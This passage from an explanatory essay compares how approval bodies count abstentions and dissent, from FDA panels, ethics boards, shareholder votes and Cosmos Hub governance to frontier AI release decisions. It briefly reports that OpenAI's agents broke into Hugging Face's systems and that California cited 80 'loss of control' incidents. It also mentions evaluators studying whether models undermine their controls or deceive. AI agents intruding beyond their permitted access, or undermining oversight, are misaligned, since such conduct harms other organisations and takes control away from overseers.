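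A panel vote still carries weight with the agency. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010–2021* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) found that the agency's later decisions agreed with panel votes in 88 percent of cases. The FDA approved 97 percent of the new drugs that panels had supported, but refused only 67 percent of those that panels had opposed. Some of the approvals after a negative vote may have followed new data, so the agency was not necessarily overruling its advisers. The comparison also can't show how much the votes influenced the agency, since the agency and its panels read the same trial results and could have reached the same conclusions independently.

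The best-known case of the FDA overruling a panel involved aducanumab, another Alzheimer's drug. In November 2020 the panel voted on whether to accept the main trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 members voted no and the other voted "uncertain", which gave the agency more information than an abstention would have. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds, its effect on protein deposits in the brain, and three panel members resigned. Because the panel's votes did not bind the agency, resigning was one of the few stronger protests open to them.

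It is much harder to establish whether dissenters are right about safety. In February 2005 a panel voted 17 to 13, with two abstentions, to keep the painkiller valdecoxib on the market despite evidence of heart risks. Seven weeks later the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw it. Ten of the 32 panel members had ties to makers of such drugs, and nine of those ten voted to keep it. Without them the panel would have voted 12 to 8 for withdrawal. The FDA sided with the minority, but on much the same evidence the panel had seen, so the case is stronger evidence that conflicts of interest can tip a vote than that dissent predicts harm.

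In July 2010, 12 of 33 panel members voted to withdraw the diabetes drug rosiglitazone because of a suspected risk of heart attacks, but the FDA restricted its use instead. In 2013, however, after experts had re-examined a large trial, the agency concluded that the data did not show the suspected increase in risk and lifted most of the restrictions.

A proper test would compare later safety warnings and withdrawals between drugs that panels backed unanimously and drugs that they backed narrowly, but the results would be hard to interpret. The FDA tends to convene panels for difficult applications, so the comparison would leave out the easy ones. It would also leave out the drugs that the FDA refused, where dissenters were most persuasive, because those drugs never build up a record of harm in ordinary use. A divided vote can lead the agency to demand stronger warnings, which may prevent injuries,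 or follow-up studies, which reveal more of the injuries that still occur. The number of known problems therefore wouldn't show whether the dissenters had judged the drug correctly.

### Ethics boards that can refuse but not be overruled

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people before it begins. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution. Under the federal regulations known as the Common Rule, a majority of the members must be present, and a study needs approval from a majority of those present. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against the study, while an absence doesn't, as long as a majority of the members are still present.

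The regulations bar members with a conflict of interest from taking part in a review, except to answer the board's questions. Whether such a member abstains or leaves the room can affect the result. Suppose ten members of a board of 15 attend, and one of them helped to design the study. Five of the others vote yes, two vote no and two abstain. If the conflicted member stays and abstains, the study has five votes out of ten, short of a majority, and fails. If that member leaves, as federal guidance recommends, it has five out of nine and passes. If only eight members attended and the conflicted member left, the remaining seven would be one short of a quorum and the board couldn't vote.

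Senior university officials can stop a study that an ethics board has approved, but they can't allow one that it has refused. By contrast, the FDA can approve a drug over its panel's objections, and the European Commission can approve a pesticide that governments failed to endorse. A doubtful member of an ethics board therefore has much more power to prevent harm than a doubtful FDA panelist or government, and much more reason to worry about blocking something useful.

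The minutes must record how many members voted for, voted against and abstained, the basis for any refusal or required change, and a summary of disputed issues and how the board resolved them. They don't have to attribute reasons to individual members. Boards seldom refuse a study outright. They usually ask the researchers to revise the consent form or add safeguards, and vote again after receiving the changes, so a nearly unanimous final vote can follow a serious disagreement. If the researchers give up instead, the study produces no results, and nobody learns whether the board was too cautious.

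## Shareholder and blockchain votes that separate protest from defeat

An FDA panelist can vote against a drug without stopping it, because the panel only gives advice. Shareholders in US companies have long been able to protest in a similar way, even in binding votes to elect directors, because the traditional rule doesn't let them defeat an unopposed candidate. Thousands of companies hold such elections every year, so researchers can check what happens to directors whom many shareholders refused to support.

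### Winning an election with one vote

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint the chief executive, set executive pay and oversee management. Each share usually carries one vote, and the board normally nominates only as many candidates as there are seats. Under plurality voting, the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed nominee needs only one yes vote, in effect an approval quorum of one. Shareholders can vote for the nominee or withhold their votes, but they can't vote no. If a nominee receives 10 million votes and 90 million are withheld, the nominee still wins. Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala (2016), in *The Power of Shareholder Votes*, describe withheld votes as abstentions that have become an informal, nonbinding way to dissent.

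Since the mid-2000s, most large US companies have switched to majority voting, under which an unopposed nominee needs more votes for than against. The ballot then offers "for", "against" and "abstain", and companies generally leave abstentions out of the count. But a sitting director who loses usually stays in office until a successor takes over or the director resigns. Many companies require such a director to offer to resign, but let the rest of the board decide whether to accept.

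People who own shares through a broker often don't say how they want to vote. Stock exchange rules let the broker vote those shares on routine matters, such as the choice of auditor, but since 2010 have not let the broker vote them in director elections. In those elections, the shares count toward attendance at the meeting but not for or against a nominee, and are called broker non-votes.

Suppose 40 million shares vote for a nominee, 35 million vote against, 5 million abstain and 20 million are broker non-votes. The nominee wins under majority voting by 40 million to 35 million. Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, by default requires ordinary motions to get a majority of the shares present and entitled to vote on them. Abstentions count toward that total and broker non-votes don't, so a motion with the same votes would fail because 40 million is exactly half of 80 million.

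### What boards did after a protest

Large protest votes are unusual. Cai, Garner and Walkling (2009) found in *Electing Directors* that even poorly performing directors typically received over 90 percent of the votes. Only the director's meeting attendance and the recommendation from ISS made much difference to the total. ISS is a proxy adviser, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote.

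Activists sometimes protest by asking other shareholders to withhold their votes. In *Do boards pay attention when institutional investor activists "just vote no"?*, Del Guercio, Seery and Woidtke (2008) trace the idea to a 1993 article in which Joseph Grundfest argued that directors would act quickly after a large withheld vote, to avoid further embarrassment. Del Guercio and colleagues found that companies' operating performance improved after such campaigns and that boards forced out chief executives more often than otherwise expected. The result for chief executives held when they controlled for other events at the time and for characteristics of the company and its chief executive.

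Cai and colleagues studied director elections with or without a campaign. When directors received fewer votes, chief executives' unexplained pay tended to fall, and companies were more likely to replace the chief executive. Companies were also more likely to drop two takeover defenses: poison pills, which make a hostile purchase more expensive, and classified boards, on which only some directors stand for election each year. But the votes had little effect on company performance. The earlier study's result may differ because activists pick companies that are doing badly and have the most room to recover.

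Dissent also seems to affect the directors themselves. Aggarwal and colleagues found that directors who faced dissent were more likely to leave the board, especially if they weren't lead directors or chairs of important committees. Those who stayed tended to move to less prominent positions. *The Power of Shareholder Votes* (Aliuddin, 2020), a summary of the published version, adds that dissent affected directors' seats at other companies. That is hard to reconcile with Cai and colleagues, who found little effect on directors' reputations. The evidence that a protest weakens a director's position is therefore more consistent for the company where it happens than for other companies.

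Companies also respond to advisory votes on executive pay, which never bind the board. *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* reports that companies with adverse results held extensive talks with shareholders, and that nearly all of them then recorded support above 80 percent. Boards may have changed their pay plans or explained the old ones better. Support might also have recovered without the talks, because a company with an unusually bad result one year often does better the next.

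### Was it the vote or the trouble behind it?

A chief executive whose company is losing money is likely both to attract protest votes and to lose the job, so dismissals after a protest don't prove that the protest caused them. Researchers can control for poor profits, but not for a problem that only the board and a few investors know about.

Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe (2012), in *The Vote Is Cast*, deal with this problem by comparing governance proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. A company where a proposal got 51 percent should be much like one where it got 49 percent, so a difference in their share prices afterward is probably due to the vote. They estimate that adopting one such proposal raises the company's value by 2.8 percent. These shareholder proposals usually don't bind the board, so the result is good evidence that a vote without legal force can have consequences.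 But the method measures the effect of getting past 50 percent, so it can't be used on plurality elections, where crossing that threshold changes nothing, or to measure what a protest by 20 or 30 percent achieves.

*All Shareholder Votes Are Not Created Equal* (2025) found that whether a director kept the seat was more than twice as sensitive to dissent from active funds, which choose the shares they hold, as to dissent from passive funds, which track an index. The study found support for the explanation that boards listen to active funds because those funds can sell their shares. It found no support for the idea that active funds are better at spotting trouble, so the companies' troubles alone probably don't explain why it mattered who cast the protest votes. The three largest managers of passive funds hold huge stakes, but had no more influence on boards than active funds run by other managers.

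Together, these studies make it likely that protest votes change what boards do, even when they can't defeat anyone. They also suggest that a board's response depends on more than the number of dissenters. A board has more reason to respond if dissenters can later do something it would dislike, such as selling their shares or backing a rival candidate.

A board also needs to know why shareholders are protesting. A withheld vote is as ambiguous as any other abstention, but proxy advisers publish reasons for their recommendations. Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2018), in *Understanding Uncontested Director Elections*, used those reasons to infer why shareholders had dissented. Their sample has 23,844 observations, one for each director, company and year, from S&P 500 companies between 2003 and 2010. They found a strong link between votes and the recommendations of ISS, a proxy adviser. A board can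 therefore make a good guess at the reasons for dissent by reading the ISS report, although a fund may follow the recommendation without sharing the reason.

### Four options on the Cosmos Hub

Plurality elections let shareholders protest but not block, while voters on the Cosmos Hub can do either. The Hub is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain, and its users vote on software upgrades, spending and other changes. They get one vote for each token of its currency, ATOM, that they have staked, or locked up to help secure the network. They stake through validators, who run the network's computers. If a token holder doesn't vote, their validator's vote also counts for those tokens.

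Cosmos voters choose "yes", "no", "no with veto" or "abstain". A no with veto counts as an ordinary no and also toward a separate veto threshold. One such vote is not enough to defeat a proposal, whereas it would be under majority with veto. Cosmos' *Governance Parameters* gives the thresholds, and its technical specification, *x/gov*, defines the total used to calculate each percentage.

| Test | Requirement | Effect of an abstention |
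|---|---|---|
| Quorum | at least 40% of all staked tokens vote | counts toward the quorum |
| Approval | yes votes exceed 50% of all votes except abstentions | none |
| Veto | no with veto stays below 33.4% of all votes, including abstentions | makes a veto harder to reach |

Suppose holders have staked 100 million tokens and 50 million of them vote: 24 million yes, 5 million no, 15 million no with veto and 6 million abstain. Turnout is 50 percent. Yes votes are 54.5 percent of the 44 million that weren't abstentions, and vetoes are 30 percent of all 50 million. The proposal passes. If 2 million of the plain no votes had been vetoes, the veto share would have been 34 percent and the proposal would have failed.

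It would also have failed if the 6 million abstaining tokens hadn't voted at all, because the veto votes would then have been 15 of 44 million, or 34.1 percent. Voters who abstain therefore make a veto less likely than if they hadn't voted, even though they may only want to be neutral.

A veto also costs the sponsors money. They and their supporters must put up a deposit of 250 ATOM before the vote. The system returns it if the proposal passes or loses in the ordinary way, but destroys it after a veto. Until 2019, sponsors also lost the deposit after an ordinary defeat. Voters ended this on the grounds that it discouraged people from proposing contentious but legitimate ideas.

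### How voters used the veto

The software has no rule for when to choose a veto over a plain no. *Establishing a definition of NoWithVeto* (Michaelides, Sutton and colleagues, 2022) collects six meanings that voters gave the veto, including a stronger no, a filter for spam, protection for minorities and a threat to leave the network. The paper warns that unless voters agree on a meaning, their only reason to choose a plain no might be the harm a veto could do to their reputations. Votes are public, and a majority could in principle remove the tokens of people who kept blocking it.

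Voters accepted their proposal to reserve the veto for spam, proposals that disproportionately harm a minority, and breaches of the Hub's rules, but not everyone in the discussion agreed. One participant voted no because they took a veto to mean that a slightly amended text might be acceptable. Another said they would always define the veto from the code.

Later in 2022 the Hub voted on Proposal 82, a plan called ATOM 2.0 to change the network's purpose and finances. Blockworks' *No With Veto* gives the result as 47.51 percent yes, 37.39 percent no with veto and 13.27 percent abstaining, which leaves 1.83 percent for plain no. Excluding abstentions, 54.8 percent voted yes, so the proposal would have passed if not for the veto. It would also have passed with the same total opposition if about four percentage points of the vote had moved from veto to plain no.

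About 95 percent of the opposing votes were vetoes, although the plan was clearly not spam. Some opponents may have thought that it harmed a minority. The first version had caused concern because it would have created a large number of new tokens in the first few months, and the developers revised it before the vote. But the figures also fit the warning that people who want to defeat a proposal will choose the strongest option if they lose nothing by doing so. One participant in the *ATOM 2.0* discussion noted that the ballot gave voters no way to support the idea but ask for the text to be reworked.

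Opponents voted very differently in January 2024 on Proposal 868, which would have let the creation of new ATOM fall to zero under certain conditions. According to DailyCoin's *Cosmos Hub Rejects ATOM Inflation Reduction Proposal*, 48.6 percent voted no, 25.1 percent voted yes, 25.9 percent abstained and only 0.4 percent used the veto. Opponents didn't need the veto because they had a majority of the non-abstaining votes.

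Voters can follow the public count and change their votes until the poll closes, so they can wait to see whether they need a veto. The analyst Hess counted about 70,000 votes on Proposal 82 from roughly 58,500 voters and validators, which suggests that many changed or recast their votes. But two proposals don't establish a pattern, and by 2024 the official definition may have made people more reluctant to veto.

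The record is much less informative about dissent that fails to block a proposal. A sponsor who wins despite many plain no votes gets the approval and the deposit back and, unlike a director, doesn't have to face the same voters a year later.

### When voters stay away

A proposal on the Hub can also fail because turnout is too low. In a discussion of Hypha's *Increase voting period to 14 days* (2025), one participant recalled a proposal to restore a broken connection to another blockchain. It won about 87 percent of the votes but failed because turnout was 39.14 percent, just below the 40 percent quorum. If opponents holding another 0.86 percent of staked tokens had voted no, the proposal would have passed with about 85 percent. This is the no-show paradox that participation quorums cause. The sponsors tried again, Hypha asked validators to vote, and the new version passed.

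The quorum remains a problem. *Cosmos Hub Validator Call* (2026), a summary of a meeting in August, estimates that about 38 percent of active voting power has historically not taken part. It also reports that three entities together could reach a third of the voting power. If all three voted to veto and their customers didn't override them, they could defeat any proposal. At a turnout of 40 percent, about 13 percent of all staked tokens is enough to veto a proposal.

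### Votes for sale and seats on a panel

Anyone with money can buy votes by buying shares or tokens. In September 2026 an attacker passed a proposal on Neutron, a blockchain related to the Cosmos Hub, and used it to take control of two financial applications. Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* puts the initial losses at $9.5 million and the price of the tokens needed to win the vote at $20,199. An outsider can't buy a seat on an expert panel this way, although a company may still influence the members by paying them for other work.

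Some blockchain organizations guard against such attacks by letting a few people cancel proposals. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found 11 that had given a veto to a designated account, typically one that several people control jointly. This arrangement is closer to an expert panel than the Cosmos ballot is, but the group can also cancel any proposal it dislikes.

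Token holders don't need to know anything about the matter they vote on. A node operator interviewed for *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025) complained that everyone on Cosmos has a say in technical and financial questions whether or not they understand them. That is one person's opinion, but a token holder's no may only show what the holder stands to lose, whereas a specialist who votes no after running a safety test provides evidence about the product.

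Panel members also lack the main source of influence that the shareholder studies identified. They can't sell a stake in the product, and they seldom vote on the same applicant every year. They can resign, but the three FDA advisers who did so over aducanumab left after the drug was approved. One advantage of a small panel is that a single dissenter is conspicuous. One vote is nearly 7 percent of a panel of 15, and the member can explain it to the people making the decision, whereas few boards would notice one small shareholder withholding a vote.

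## Who approves high-risk AI deployments now, and by what rule

A company can release a powerful AI model without a vote by any outside panel. At the leading developers, executives make the decision, sometimes on a committee's advice. Outside evaluators have had a larger role since September 2026, but they write reports and don't vote.

### Decisions by executives

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI grades its models by how much harm their capabilities could do. It doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The chief executive or a designee then approves or rejects the recommendation.

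The advisory group therefore can't block a release even if all its members oppose it. No voting rule for the group is public, so outsiders can't tell whether it votes or what the chief executive learns when members disagree.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the decision to two people in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to inform the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. This resembles a unanimity rule for two members, except that the officer works at the company the chief executive runs.

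Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025), a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels can go to general release only after a "corporate governance body" finds the written argument for the model's safety adequate. The framework doesn't name this body or specify who sits on it or how they vote.

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board reviewed it. Microsoft first denied the report, then confirmed it. A counting rule that favors members with doubts does little for them if one of the companies can deploy a model before the vote. The board's voting rule isn't public, and its present status is unclear. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives it no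 part in approving a release.

### Directors who can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has the strongest published power to stop an OpenAI release. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about the committee when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

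How well the committee uses this power is in dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the nonprofit must account for its handling of the incident, including how quickly OpenAI resumed training and testing the same models. The group sees early signs that the nonprofit's oversight falls short of what the restructuring agreements were meant to secure.

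No special voting rule for the committee is public. Under Delaware corporate law, a committee of directors acts by default by a majority of the members present, unless the company's own rules require more, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

As in the Bundesrat, whether an abstention helps or hinders a proposal depends on the motion. Suppose five directors attend and vote on halting a release. Two vote yes, one votes no and two abstain. The motion fails because two is less than half of five, and the release goes ahead. If the company instead needs the committee's approval, and the directors split the same way on a motion to approve, that motion also fails, but the model stays unreleased. A director who abstains because the evidence is unclear helps the company in the first case and hinders it in the second, and might not notice the difference.

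The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks other companies for a similar committee. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, the accord is voluntary and has four layers:

- controls inside the company, such as monitoring a model's capabilities during training and deployment
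- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's clauses on auditing and board oversight. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. A committee could reasonably read this as a duty to hold back an unsafe model, but the clauses contain no voting rule and don't explicitly give the committee or the auditor the power to hold one back. The accord doesn't prescribe a testing method or create a common auditor, so each company can choose its own auditor.

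### Evaluators who report from inside

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator works for an outside organization but has access to the developer's internal systems.

Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access as the company's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

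Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the purpose is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic can't publish all its safety evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but METR can examine the evidence and publish its conclusions.

These publication rights are the closest the arrangement comes to a recorded no vote. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can then publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers, so readers at least learn that the two sides disagree. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks for Anthropic, examines only one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

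In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Their tasks differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR is running two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
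- Transluce is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception.
- Goodfire is analyzing models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. If OpenAI withheld something important, Apollo could presumably say so publicly without disclosing the material. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises insights for the public as well as the company.

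Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics argue that the pilot falls well short. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge.

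Employees may also hesitate to speak even where the rules let them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two also reported that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear could keep evaluators from learning about failed tests and reporting them.

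The clearest proposal for recording disagreement is AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people. It calls on developers to embed several organizations with different expertise and to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees. The European committee that assesses medicines already publishes its members' divergent positions, but its members also vote, whereas the letter would give evaluators no say in the release decision.

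The table compares the powers of these parties before a release.

| Party | Power over the release | Abstention and dissent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | advises | no public voting rule |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | can halt it | abstention works as a no under the Delaware default |
| METR at Anthropic | reports | publishes its findings and can contest redactions |
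| SecureBio at Anthropic | reports | publishes only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | reports | can explain the limits of its work |
| Auditor under the accord | reports | no rule in the accord |
| Board committee under the accord | oversees repairs | no rule in the accord |

### American governments

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that sets up a pre-release review of "covered frontier models". PPC Land (2026) describes the review as voluntary, so a developer can release a model without it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

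California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, is compulsory but doesn't require approval either. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on new models when they deploy them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must also describe how they use outside assessors. Legislators dropped a clause that would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under both this law and the EU's AI Act.

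A state can still sue a company after the fact, and a court can order the company to change its conduct, but a lawsuit is a slow substitute for a decision before release. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

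### Votes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, judging whether someone can get credit, and identifying people by their faces. For most of these uses, the supplier will assess its own compliance. Some biometric systems will need a certificate from a notified body, a testing organization designated by a government. Member states will not vote on the system in either case, although they do vote on pesticides.

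The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must test them and reduce "systemic" risks, but they don't need permission to release them. The European Commission can investigate a model and ask its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

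An alert must include the facts and the panel's reasons, but Article 90 doesn't require the panel to include dissenting views. The Act sets no majority for issuing an alert and leaves the procedure to a separate regulation, which the Commission adopted in 2025. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers after informing the member states' representatives, but doesn't itself restrict the model. An expert who abstains on an alert is therefore abstaining on whether to start an inquiry, a much smaller step than blocking a product.

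The European Artificial Intelligence Board has one representative from each of the 27 member states. It advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently, but it doesn't approve models. The AI Office attends its meetings without voting. The representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, and those rules set how it votes on everything else. The Act doesn't specify what the two thirds is a share of. If all members count, 18 must vote yes. If only yes and no votes count and six representatives abstain, 14 are enough.

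Member states have more formal power in the committee that votes on the Commission's implementing acts, which fill in the details of the law. These acts can approve a code of practice for general-purpose models or set technical requirements for high-risk systems. A vote can affect every model on the market, but the committee doesn't approve individual models. It uses the same qualified majority as the pesticide committee and, like that committee, can deliver no opinion.

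A deadlock may have a different effect here. The rule that stops the Commission after a first vote with no opinion covers only drafts on health or safety and a few other subjects. On other subjects, the Commission can adopt the draft at once unless a simple majority of all the member states (at least 14) opposes it. If 13 states vote no and 14 abstain, the Commission can adopt a draft that no government voted for.

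The choice among these rules could be contested for a given AI measure, because the Act aims to protect health and safety but also regulates matters such as documentation. A government that wants to block a draft would be safer voting no than abstaining.

### Proposals for company ethics boards

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier described how an AI company could create a board to oversee risky decisions, including model releases. The board could be part of the company or a separate organization under contract to it. They expected almost any board to decide by voting, and they listed the choices it would face about majorities, quorums, proxies and minutes.

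The list includes abstention. Members might abstain, they wrote, because they feel poorly informed, are uncertain, or "mildly disapprove" of a decision but don't want to actively oppose it. A board could permit abstention always, never, or only for some decisions, and members with a conflict of interest would have to abstain. The list doesn't cover how to count abstentions, though the proposed majorities partly settle this.

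Schuett and colleagues suggest requiring a majority of either the whole board or the members present. In their examples, a board of ten needs six votes under the first method, and a meeting of seven needs four under the second. An abstention has the same effect as a no vote under both methods, yet they call each threshold a simple majority. A board that copied this wording could easily choose a stricter rule than it intended.

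They also warn that a high threshold or quorum could bias a board toward inaction. If a board can only intervene against a release, as OpenAI's committee of directors can, a high threshold chosen out of caution would make the board less cautious, because more members would have to agree before it could intervene.

Schuett and colleagues come closest to a partial vote with quadratic voting, which lets members express how strongly they feel. Each member gets a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on a proposal uses *n*² credits. A member with 100 credits for the year could register a mild objection to each of 100 proposals, with one vote apiece, or cast ten votes against a single proposal. Schuett and colleagues mention the method only briefly and expect most boards to prefer one vote per person. They don't propose a separate weight for abstentions, and perhaps no one in AI governance has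 yet argued for one in print.

Whether the vote binds the company depends largely on the board's legal form. A contract could make an external board's decisions enforceable, perhaps with penalties, but the company could still break the contract and pay. An internal board could hardly bind the company at all. Schuett and colleagues think a board would reduce risk more effectively if its decisions were binding, but they expect many companies to resist being bound.

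A compromise they mention would let the company's directors override the ethics board by the same majority. If this means the majority the board actually reached, a nine-to-one vote against a release would be harder to override than a six-to-four vote. A doubtful member's vote would matter even after the result was certain, and an abstention would weaken the board's position.

Existing boards had mixed records when Schuett and colleagues wrote. Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, but not about the release of AI models. It decided by a majority of members present and did not let members abstain on cases. Google closed an advisory council one week after announcing it. At Axon, which makes police equipment, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for drones with tasers in schools without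 first consulting them. Members who resign in protest attract attention, but they can no longer take part in the board's decisions.

### Proposals for an international body

Work on how states might jointly govern advanced AI has mostly drawn on existing international organizations. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) describes the basic tradeoff. Requiring more states to agree makes decisions slower and harder to reach, but gives a majority less chance to exploit the rest. Surveys of these organizations usually sort them by whether they require unanimity, decide by majority, or give some states more votes than others, but these categories leave out how an organization counts abstentions.

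Intelsat, which ran a global satellite network from 1964 to 2001, is one of the suggested models. It weighted votes by how much each member used the network. Under its first agreements, a major decision needed support from the United States and from other members with between 8.5 and 12.5 percent of the votes. The United States could therefore block a decision alone but not pass one alone. Only votes in favor counted toward the requirement, so a smaller member's abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

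The International Atomic Energy Agency, another common model, has a 35-country Board of Governors that decides most matters by a majority of the yes and no votes. The agency inspects nuclear facilities and sets safety standards, but national regulators license the reactors. A similar AI agency might vote on standards without ever voting on whether to approve a particular AI system.

The International Seabed Authority is closer to an approval body because it grants contracts for exploring and mining the deep seabed. An expert commission reviews each application. If the commission recommends approval, the Authority's Council of 36 states can reject the application only by a two-thirds majority of the members voting yes or no, including a majority in each of the Council's groups of states. If the Council does not decide in time, normally within 60 days, the application counts as approved.

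Suppose 20 states vote to reject an application, 12 vote to accept it and 4 abstain. The opponents have 62.5 percent of the 32 votes, short of two thirds, so the application succeeds even though most of the Council voted to reject it. If the four abstaining states had voted to reject it, the opponents would have had exactly two thirds and could have stopped it, provided they also had majorities in the groups.

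## Testing the rules on a joint AI approval decision

As far as public documents show, no body lets a developer, outside evaluators and governments vote together on releasing an AI model, so this section compares counting rules using a hypothetical panel. The panel has nine members: the developer, five evaluation organizations and three regulators. They decide whether the developer may release one version of a model to the public. If they refuse, the model stays unreleased until the developer changes it and applies again. The panel and the calculations about it are original illustrations, not published results.

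### What a worried member can do

A member's tests may reveal something troubling, such as a safeguard that failed twice in fifty trials, without convincing the member that the model is too dangerous to release. The table shows what happens if every worried member objects in the mildest way the rule allows and everyone else votes yes.

| Rule | Mildest objection | 6 yes, 3 worried | 4 yes, 5 worried |
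|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | abstain | approved | approved |
| Absolute majority | abstain, which works as a no | approved | refused |
| Unanimity | vote no, which blocks | refused | refused |
| Unanimity with non-blocking abstention | abstain | approved | approved |
| Majority with veto, five yes votes needed | plain no | approved | refused |

Under a simple majority, the four yes votes in the last column win because nobody voted no. If the five worried members had voted no instead, approval would have failed by five votes to four. The result therefore depends on how members express their doubts as well as on how many members have them.

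Under an absolute majority, a worried member can dissent without stopping the release if five others vote yes. No member can stop the release alone, however serious the problem they have found.

Under strict unanimity, a member with a mild objection can only block the release or vote yes, perhaps with a written reservation. Allowing abstentions that don't block solves this but creates a worse problem. If the developer applying for approval votes yes and the other eight members abstain, the release goes ahead on the developer's vote alone. The same can happen under a simple majority.

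Majority with veto counts a plain no exactly as an absolute majority does, but also gives a veto to a member who finds something much worse. A worried member can therefore vote no, adding one piece of negative evidence to the count, without using the veto.

### How many negative findings should stop a release

Suppose each member runs one test that is right 70 percent of the time, that the tests err independently, and that the model is beforehand as likely to be dangerous as safe. Let *k* be the number of negative results and *L* be how many times worse a wrong approval is than a wrong refusal. Each negative result cancels a positive one, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁹⁻²ᵏ to 1 that the model is safe. The panel should refuse if

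*L* > (7/3)⁹⁻²ᵏ.

| *L* | Refuse from | Yes votes needed | Safe models refused | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 negatives | 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 4 negatives | 6 | 27% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 3 negatives | 7 | 54% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 2 negatives | 8 | 80% | 0.04% |
| 400 | 1 negative | 9 | 96% | 0.002% |

Unanimity is the right rule for these tests only when *L* is between 377 and 2,050. Above 2,050, the panel should refuse even if all nine results are positive, so voting is pointless. A panel considering catastrophic harm could easily put *L* above 2,050, and it would then need better tests more than a stricter rule.

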